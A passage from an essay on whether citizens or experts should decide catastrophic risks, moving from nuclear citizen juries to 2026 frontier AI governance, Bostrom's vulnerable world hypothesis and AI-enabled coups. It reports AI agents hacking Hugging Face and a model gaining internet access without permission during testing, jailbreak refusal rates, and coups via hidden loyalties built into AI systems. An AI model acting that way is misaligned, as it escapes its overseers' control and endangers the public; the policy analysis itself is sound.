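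South Australia reached a very different result in 2016. A royal commission had recommended that the state pursue a facility to store and dispose of other countries' high-level nuclear waste, which it expected to be very profitable. Premier Jay Weatherill, who was interested in the plan, asked a first jury of about 50 citizens to identify the main issues. A second jury of about 350 then met over six days in October and November to decide whether the state should go ahead, and under what conditions.

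Two-thirds of the second jury opposed the plan under any circumstances. They doubted the financial forecasts, which depended heavily on a single consultancy and on prices in a market that did not yet exist. Many did not trust the government to manage the project, and they gave great weight to Aboriginal communities' objections. The leader of the opposition withdrew his party's support. Weatherill first suggested a referendum, then abandoned the plan in 2017.

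Supporters of the facility argued that people with strong views were more likely to volunteer for the jury and that the jurors had heard too many hostile witnesses. Self-selection was a problem for this jury, as it is for deliberative polls. The jury was also too large for everyone to discuss the evidence together. But the jurors' doubts about the financial case were reasonable, and Dahl expected people outside a profession to question expert assumptions in this way.

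Both panels disappointed the leaders who had convened them, one by supporting nuclear construction and the other by rejecting a nuclear project. Deliberation did not push people towards a single answer, and the organisers did not control the result, though neither case can show that the panel was right.

The lesson applies best to weapons decisions that take years and depend mostly on public evidence, such as whether to replace a fleet of submarines or promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Citizens deciding on a new generation of missiles would have to judge costs over many decades, as the South Australians did. The lesson does not apply to a launch under attack, and secrecy would limit it in other cases. A panel on targeting could not check many of the official estimates, whereas the jurors in Adelaide could question the consultants' figures.

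The cases also differ morally, because the Korean and Australian participants were deciding largely about risks to their own country, while most of the people killed in a first strike would be foreigners. Dill and colleagues found that preferring compatriots to foreign civilians helps explain who supports nuclear strikes. Studying reactor safety does not test whether deliberation would weaken that preference.

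### What polls and panels measure, and how to compare them

An opinion poll measures what people think given what they already know. A survey experiment adds a little controlled information and usually limits the choices. Slovic and colleagues first asked respondents to choose between a nuclear strike and continuing the ground war, so nobody could propose a ceasefire. Respondents who chose the strike did not necessarily think it was the best available policy.

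A deliberating panel shows what people conclude after they have learned more, questioned witnesses and listened to one another. Its members can ask for options that nobody offered them, and they have to give reasons to people who disagree. They may also follow a persuasive neighbour or a biased adviser. A panel is therefore a better guide than a poll to what informed citizens might support, although a poll is a better guide to how the public would react to tomorrow's news. The survey results do not refute Dahl's proposal for a minipopulus, because he meant it to change the conditions in which people answer such questions.

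None of these studies compares deliberating citizens with deliberating officials. Such a study would give both groups the same scenarios. The enemy would have nuclear weapons in some scenarios but not in others. The study would randomly assign members of each group to answer at once or after several days of study, using briefing materials approved by advocates on both sides. Researchers would count how many people would launch. They would also check whether answers changed when they described the same outcome as lives saved or as deaths, or added an extreme option to the list. A further round with a ten-minute limit would test how much of the benefit of deliberation remained under time pressure.

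The study would have to be large. If about half of each sample would approve a strike, researchers need about 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10², or 392, independent people per sample to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points at the usual 5 percent significance level. If citizens deliberate in groups of 20 and influence one another as much as in the earlier example of the minipopulus, each sample of citizens has to be 2.9 times as large, or about 1,140 people.

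Officials would be harder to recruit. If 100 took part, roughly the number of Bundestag members in the German survey, and they deliberated in groups of the same size, the study could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. Researchers could reduce this problem by repeating the study in several countries, but officials willing to spend days on it might not be typical of those who would advise a president.

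If informed citizens were about as restrained and consistent as officials, defenders of guardianship would lose much of their empirical case for excluding citizens from decisions that can wait. If informed citizens were still much more willing than officials to bomb cities, supporters of democratic control could no longer blame a lack of information and would have to explain why the public should have more power over first use. Neither result would establish how many foreign civilians a government may kill to save its own soldiers, because the researchers would have no correct answer to compare with the participants' answers.

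## Who decides about catastrophic risk from AI

Governments built every nuclear arsenal, but private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These companies are called frontier AI developers, and two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both accept that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Someone might use it to make a biological weapon or attack essential computer networks, or people might lose control of a system that acts on its own.

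In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added AI companies to the list of dangers, which he admitted was "somewhat awkward" for someone in his job. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as reasoning that the companies control large data centres and know the most about how to use the best models, and that some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

At the end of 2026, these companies decide whether to train a new system, how much risk to accept, when to pause, when to release and what to disclose. Dahl's distinction between delegated and alienated authority can be applied to each decision by asking whether citizens or their representatives know its terms, can judge them, and can take the authority back.

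### How much risk to accept

OpenAI set its own limits on risk in a policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, the company may not release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. A group of the company's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, oversees the policy and recommends safeguards.

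OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had rated so highly. In the same document, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, which began two days later.

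OpenAI had therefore written the standard, run most of the tests, graded the model and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient. It deserves some credit for publishing a rating that delayed its product. But applying the word "sufficiently" requires a judgement about how much danger other people should have to live with, and the policy gives no numerical threshold for that.

One published result shows how much that word leaves undecided. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who made eight would have about a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.915⁸) of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, including monitoring that can stop a task, so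 this is not the chance of a successful attack. An engineer can measure the refusal rate, but whether it is high enough depends on how many people will try, how much harm one success could do and how much weight the benefits deserve.

### When to pause and when to start again

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It waited longer to resume its larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It restarted the main run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed these decisions to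 the attack, early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in the company's own research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety work.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic paused some of its own reinforcement learning, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Its agents had also taken unauthorised action on the internet during testing. In September, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model gained internet access without permission. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

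These decisions delayed the companies and probably cost them money, so they have sometimes put safety first. But each company chose when to stop, set the conditions for starting again and decided for itself whether it had met them.

Such terms can easily change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

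Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November Amodei announced that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data, would start in January at the earliest. The delay would be at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

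Anthropic appears to be doing real work during the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was too slow.

In February, Anthropic gave up its duty to pause, and in November it chose to pause. The public could read about both decisions but had no part in either and could not have reversed them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That promise may be sincere, but it depends on the company's judgment of its own product.

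### Who may use a model, and for what

Companies also choose who gets a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore decided how much inconvenience ordinary users should accept in exchange for protection from attackers. Governments often make such decisions, for example when they restrict explosives.

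In Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the government objected to a company's limits on the use of its AI. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the measures in court in March.

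Slocombe's defence of control by an elected executive seems to support the department's position, because voters had elected Trump, not Amodei. A company that can forbid an elected government to do something lawful holds a kind of political power. Yet the two restrictions protected citizens against powers that many of them would not want any government to have, and a private firm may normally decline to sell a service. Congress could have decided whether the armed forces may use AI for mass surveillance or let it choose targets, but it had passed no law settling either question. The limits therefore depended on a contract negotiation, which the public followed mainly through statements from the two parties.

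### What the companies tell the public

AI companies publish far more about their work than nuclear planners do. OpenAI released detailed results from its cyber tests of Astra before releasing the model, and Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages. But a long report can leave out what matters most. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

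Disclosure has been weakest after incidents. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI did not establish until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. In another case, Australia learned only after a delay of a breach of its Medicare portal, the website for the country's public health insurance. Until a government knows about a breach, it cannot protect the people whose records are at risk or question the decisions that led to it. A few laws now require developers to report some serious incidents, but Australians cannot vote in the places where companies train the leading models.

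On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on each frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei wanted companies to start without waiting for legislation because "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

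The scheme began on 15 October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. The company may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how the models are built. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may also tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of the scheme's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

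Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason resembles the case for keeping bomb designs secret. The second arises from competition between developers and protects the company more than the public.

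Critics doubt that the evaluators can do the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave some risks unexamined. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but thinks the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

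Even with more staff, the main difference from banking would remain. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation and can criticise a decision but not overrule it. Its reports could still help citizens and legislators a good deal, since the public would no longer depend entirely on the company's own account. This arrangement makes the experts' work easier to check, and is close to the outside peer review that von Hippel recommended for nuclear policy in 1981.

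### An accord without legal force

The US government's most visible response has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as a one-page document with four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works. It should also have an outside evaluator assess the safeguards and a committee of independent directors oversee them. The heads of several other technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

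Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

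Supporters could argue that this is delegation, since an elected president agreed publicly to terms short enough for anyone to read. But the accord does not specify how much risk a company may accept or what must happen if an auditor finds that its safeguards do not work. It also gives Trump no new powers to punish a company that breaks it. The directors on the oversight committee answer to the company and its shareholders. The accord does give the public a standard for criticising the signatories, and the signatories agreed to develop common rules that might later become law.

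Amodei has asked Congress for binding rules, and thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Dahl's test, decision by decision

The table applies the three parts of the test to the main decisions as they stood at the end of 2026.

| Decision | Who makes it | What citizens know | What makes it hard to judge | Who could take it back |
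|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new system | Company executives | Whatever plans and delays the company announces | Details of computing power and training are commercial secrets | Legislatures, by law |
| Accept a level of risk | The company, under its own policy | The policy and selected test results | Key terms such as "sufficiently" have no agreed measure | Legislatures; the company can also rewrite its policy |
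| Pause or resume | Company executives | The announcement and the stated reasons | The company decides whether it has met its own conditions | Legislatures, by law |
| Release a model | Company executives, with advice from safety staff | Results published around the time of release | Outsiders have little time to check them | Legislatures; customers can refuse to buy |
| Disclose an incident | Usually the developer, sometimes the victim | What either of them reveals | People cannot judge an incident they have not heard of | Legislatures, through reporting laws |
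| Set limits on military use | The company and the Department of War | Public statements from both sides | Contracts and military uses are largely secret | Congress, by law |

Citizens fare best on access to information. Anyone can read the definition of a Critical cyber capability, whereas American voters in the 1960s knew nothing of their country's standing orders for nuclear war. Most people will never read these policies, but journalists, researchers and legislators can read and explain them. The public knows least about future training, because companies treat their plans as trade secrets.

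Citizens have more trouble judging the terms, partly because the subject is technical. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that society would soon face the question of how much more intelligent than people it wants AI to be. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI considers perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, the most promising basis for setting those limits, alongside other tests.

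Altman's question is a moral one in Dahl's sense, because it is about what kind of future people want, but the proposed measure is instrumental. A voter could reasonably want AI's decisions to stay understandable to people but have no idea what perplexity score that implies. The specialists who turn that wish into a number would greatly influence the answer. Dahl ran into the same difficulty with estimates of escalation in nuclear war.

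Few people outside the companies can take the authority back. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, but a biological attack would also harm people who have never used AI. Shareholders have some power over Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News. But they bought their shares to make money, and the rest of the public would bear most of the damage from a catastrophe. Mill's warning applies here, because people need some way to defend their interests when those interests differ from the decision-makers'.

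The remaining option is for a legislature to require a licence before training or give a regulator power to block a release. The legislature would have time to act. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra almost four weeks before the release, and Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks. An attack by an AI system might need a response within seconds, and OpenAI already uses automatic monitors for that purpose, but nobody has to decide within minutes whether to train or release a model. Citizens have therefore alienated this authority more loosely than the nuclear launch decision, because they could recover much of it through ordinary laws, although they mostly have not done so.

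### Private rivals in place of a commander

American voters can help choose the president, who controls the nuclear arsenal, but they cannot see the war plans. Citizens can read a good deal about the plans for AI, though they elect none of the people who make the decisions.

Ownership also changes what the charge of guardianship means. The companies gained these decisions by building products that no law prohibited, and citizens never delegated the decisions to them. The companies also don't claim a right to rule. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, which no guardian in Plato's sense would concede. The arrangement still resembles guardianship because, for now, a few executives set the level of risk for everyone else and justify many of their choices by what they know about their models.

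People can form opinions about AI by using it, which they cannot do with nuclear weapons. A teacher or a programmer can see what an AI system does well and where it fails, but only in the version that companies offer to the public. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra came from a version with fewer restrictions than the standard product, so an ordinary user could spend months with Astra and never see the abilities that made it Critical.

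Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads good practices because recruits and customers ask for them. When people accept jobs at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says those companies then usually become more interested in it. OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, which fits his account. OpenAI also argues that competition helps prevent any one company from gaining too much power.

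Competition discourages restraint. Anthropic tied its willingness to pause to its lead over competitors, and OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The people who decide therefore lack some of the information they need to judge the total risk.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of six developers independently accepts a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁶, or nearly 6 percent. No company chose that total, so the public could not hold any single decision-maker responsible for it. If one company stopped, the total would fall only to about 5 percent, and it might fall less if that company's customers and engineers moved to a more reckless rival.

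## Arguments for and against expert control of AI risk

A society could respond to a total risk that nobody chose by giving citizens more say, or by leaving the dangerous decisions to fewer, more careful people. The best-known argument pointing toward the second option predates ChatGPT.

### A technology that destroys by default

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

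He illustrates the danger by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that discovered this first might close university physics departments, but it could not explain why without revealing the method, and some of the excluded students would work it out. In his optimistic version, states would turn to informers, police raids on homes and executions on the spot after a few cities were destroyed, while in his pessimistic version order would break down entirely.

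The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

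Deterrence and persuasion would not be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He estimates that halving this group would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten. Halving the group then helps only if that number lies between the group's new and old sizes, which has a probability of log₁₀2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percent.

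The two remaining general remedies are policing strong enough to intercept almost any attacker and global governance strong enough to restrain states. To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI programs would watch the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, for a total of less than 1 percent of world output.

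AI could fit the hypothesis in more than one way. A model that guided amateurs through making a pandemic virus would resemble the easy nuclear bomb. Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that might give an advantage to whichever state struck first. Each state would then have a reason to attack, even though all would be better off if none did.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. His argument also does not always require guardians. The policing he has in mind would target acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. For example, a legislature could ban unlicensed work on dangerous viruses. This would be delegation in Dahl's terms, because citizens would know the rule and could vote for people who promised to repeal it.

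Two parts of the argument do lead towards guardianship. If the danger is a recipe, publishing the reasons for a rule may itself be dangerous, so citizens have to take those reasons on trust. Bostrom also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. People in other countries would not have delegated any authority to that superpower.

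### Faster than a legislature

Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a clear warning before acting. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, leaving hours or days to respond, while international agreements can take decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Speed is also a concern in AI research. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and finds that the pace of AI development is a common objection to copying the international nuclear inspectorate. Amodei gave a similar reason for starting his evaluator scheme without waiting for legislation.

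An emergency response may have to be fast, but preparing for one is slow. Bostrom himself says the surveillance system he describes would take many years to build. A legislature could use that time to decide who may order a data centre to shut down, on what evidence and for how long. The need for speed therefore justifies letting a small body act in an emergency, much as officers interpret satellite warnings of a missile attack, but it does not justify letting that body define its own powers.

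The Cold War example is also evidence against guardianship. The people who failed to disarm were mostly small groups of leaders, officials and specialists, the closest thing nuclear policy had to guardians. Most voters in the 1982 freeze referendums, by contrast, wanted to stop the arms race. The slow progress of disarmament is therefore a poor reason to give more power to the kind of people who were in charge of it.

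### One project in place of several

A more modest proposal is to put the most advanced AI development in a single organisation. Hatz mentions that policymakers and researchers have suggested a government effort like the Manhattan Project or a shared research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

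Centralisation would remove the problem of a total risk that nobody chose. Replacing the six developers in the example with one equally careful developer would cut the annual risk from nearly 6 percent to 1 percent. A single project could also pause without losing customers to a rival. If the state ran the project, an elected government would be accountable for the result, which would satisfy Slocombe's idea of democratic control better than six company boards do.

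The arithmetic assumes that the single project would be as careful as each of the six companies. Without domestic competitors, it might have no outsider able to recognise its mistakes, and if its risk exceeded 6 percent a year, the public would have been safer with the six companies. Foreign competitors would remain, and a national project might lead them to hurry. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international atomic control because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI plan that locks in one country's lead the same way.

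A state project would probably be secret, and nuclear history suggests that secrecy might gain it little. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies catastrophic risk, notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. He expects the central ideas of a secret AI project to leak at a similar rate, keeping rivals close behind. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's own deliberations. A government takeover would give voters an indirect way to remove the people in charge, which they lack with company executives, but it might also hide the information they need to decide whether to use it.

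### Who defines the danger

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise the field of existential risk, which studies the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The field produced much of the case for extraordinary precautions, and both of them worked at university centres in it. They argue that people with unusual values define the danger, estimate its size and then recommend exceptional powers to prevent it.

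Cremer and Kemp call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in going beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Strong longtermists hold that the best choice is often the one with the best expected effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were men. These surveys cover only philosophers and members of one association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept these ideas.

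People's values affect how they define existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's early work, humanity suffers one if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war, although many people would call that society a success. Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's "longterm potential", is more neutral, but somebody still has to say what that potential is before anyone can identify threats to it.

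The definition affects how the risk is measured. A common method is to multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. Assume a 1 percent chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, then saves 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² lives in expectation. That is far more than the number of people alive today, so a tiny and unmeasurable reduction in risk could outweigh almost anything the living might want. The result comes almost entirely from the assumed number of future people and the decision to count each of them equally. Technical knowledge cannot settle how much unborn generations should count, just as it cannot settle Dahl's choice between two nuclear strategies.

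Cremer and Kemp fear that such numbers could justify extreme measures. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to threats by expanding emergency powers and hiding how they use them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, after adjusting for the disaster's severity. This is weak evidence that the powers caused the deaths, because governments may use more of them when a disaster is going badly in ways that a severity measure misses.

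Advocates of expert control cite nuclear weapons as their main precedent. They argue that the growing stockpile and the threat of sudden war justified giving one person the power to launch. This describes the modern defence of sole authority better than its origin, because sole authority was established before any other country had the bomb.

The critics overstate Bostrom's position when they present the freedom tags as his preferred solution, because he says he is not judging whether such surveillance would be worth having. But they can fairly reply that he published the argument in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk that more than 2.5 million people had viewed. A politician could easily take the recommendation and leave out the qualifications.

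They also complained that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies, because many of its members thought stopping them was impossible or undesirable. This is less true now. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that more than 133,000 people have signed a statement calling for international action against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The statement comes from the Future of Life Institute, which belongs to the field the two critics described.

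### Advising and ruling

Specialising in a neglected problem does not give a small group power over anyone. Somebody has to notice a danger before the public does, and the first people to study it will rarely be representative of humanity. The physicist Leo Szilard worried about atomic bombs years before most governments did. Elected politicians can ignore what scholars propose, as Truman did when his scientific advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb.

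Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply and answer that the scholars are deliberately gaining influence. By 2021 the UN secretary-general had referred to existential risks in a report, Prime Minister Boris Johnson had cited Ord, and a think tank was passing researchers' advice to the British government. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given about $196 million in grants for work on potential risks from AI. Some wealthy donors also held advisory positions at the institutes they funded.

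Influence of this kind is normal in a democracy. Doctors, unions and environmental groups all try to persuade governments, and people don't call a doctor a guardian for warning about a disease. But it can still fail van Buuren's test that a pressure group's power should roughly match its numbers. A few donors who finance most of a field's research have far more influence over its priorities than their numbers justify. Even so, somebody else makes the decision, and rival advisers can contest what the donors say.

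The reply fails when the people who warn of the danger also control the response to it, as Amodei does at Anthropic. A chief executive who believes the world must build advanced AI carefully can act on that view and expose everyone else to the consequences, while a scholar can only argue for it.

Unrepresentative values also matter less when people share a goal than when safety has to be weighed against other concerns. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people probably agree that humanity should avoid extinction. A transhumanist and a farmer who has never heard of transhumanism can both want to prevent an engineered plague. But they may disagree about how much privacy to give up to prevent one, or whether building a more powerful AI system to detect plagues is worth the danger.

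The two critics expect voters to restrain extreme policies, partly because voters would be among the victims. As evidence, they say surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, but the Iran experiments suggest otherwise. Voters may well refuse to be sacrificed for a distant utopia, but those results give less reason to expect them to protect foreigners.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

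In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove the need for their help.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions then adopt. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the most capable systems for planning, hacking and designing weapons. A single centralised project would worsen this last danger, because its leaders might have abilities that no court, legislature or rival company could match.

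The concern about AI-enabled coups takes Scarry's argument about soldiers further. A nuclear launch still requires officers to pass on the order and crews to turn keys, and AI could remove even that weak check. A coup is also a domestic threat, whereas a nuclear arsenal is of little use for governing the country that owns it.

Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and the argument depends on AI systems more capable and reliable than today's. The risk is therefore speculative in the same way as many of the catastrophes guardians would be meant to prevent. Anyone who thinks those catastrophes are plausible enough to justify concentrating power should also take the risk of a coup seriously, since the same capabilities would make it possible.

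The two dangers call for opposite policies. Giving everyone access to the most capable systems would make a coup harder, but it would also give dangerous tools to the people Bostrom fears. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing important capabilities among several bodies that can check one another, along with audits for hidden loyalties and rules against using AI to seize power. A government could follow this advice and still keep the most dangerous functions from the public. Having several private companies is only a partial safeguard, because one could gain a large lead and its leaders could misuse it.

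Bostrom, too, warns that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key, and that one pernicious group could capture a world government and prevent any later reform. He suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone can use a surveillance system. This would be a constraint if the parties were independent, but in an emergency the government that appoints them would have a strong reason to choose people who will agree.

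### Judging a delegate who knows more

Dahl's patient understands enough about an operation to refuse it. Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled are roughly comparable in this way. People can hold an authority to account only if they can follow its reasons, assess its results and contest its decisions.

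Rost examines what would happen if a superintelligent AI system held a limited public office. A constitution would restrict its role, people could suspend it, and its authority would need regular renewal. He also assumes that the system tries to do its job. He applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from arbitrary power, limits on scope, and resilience. The system fails four of them because of the gap in ability between it and people. Rost thinks that better institutions might limit its scope and make the arrangement more resilient. But he doubts that existing theory can explain how such a system could be legitimate, or how people could be free from arbitrary power under it.

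Central banking is an example of oversight where the gap in expertise is smaller. Most legislators know less economics than the bankers, but with their own economists' help they can check whether inflation is on target. Even if the bank explains itself poorly, they can question its leaders and replace them. Rost argues that with a system far beyond human ability, these safeguards would fail together, because each requires somebody who can evaluate what the system has done.

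Rost distinguishes ordinary secrecy from his hypothetical case, in which people could examine everything and still not follow the reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its maker treated the method as a trade secret. People could have understood COMPAS if they had been able to examine it.

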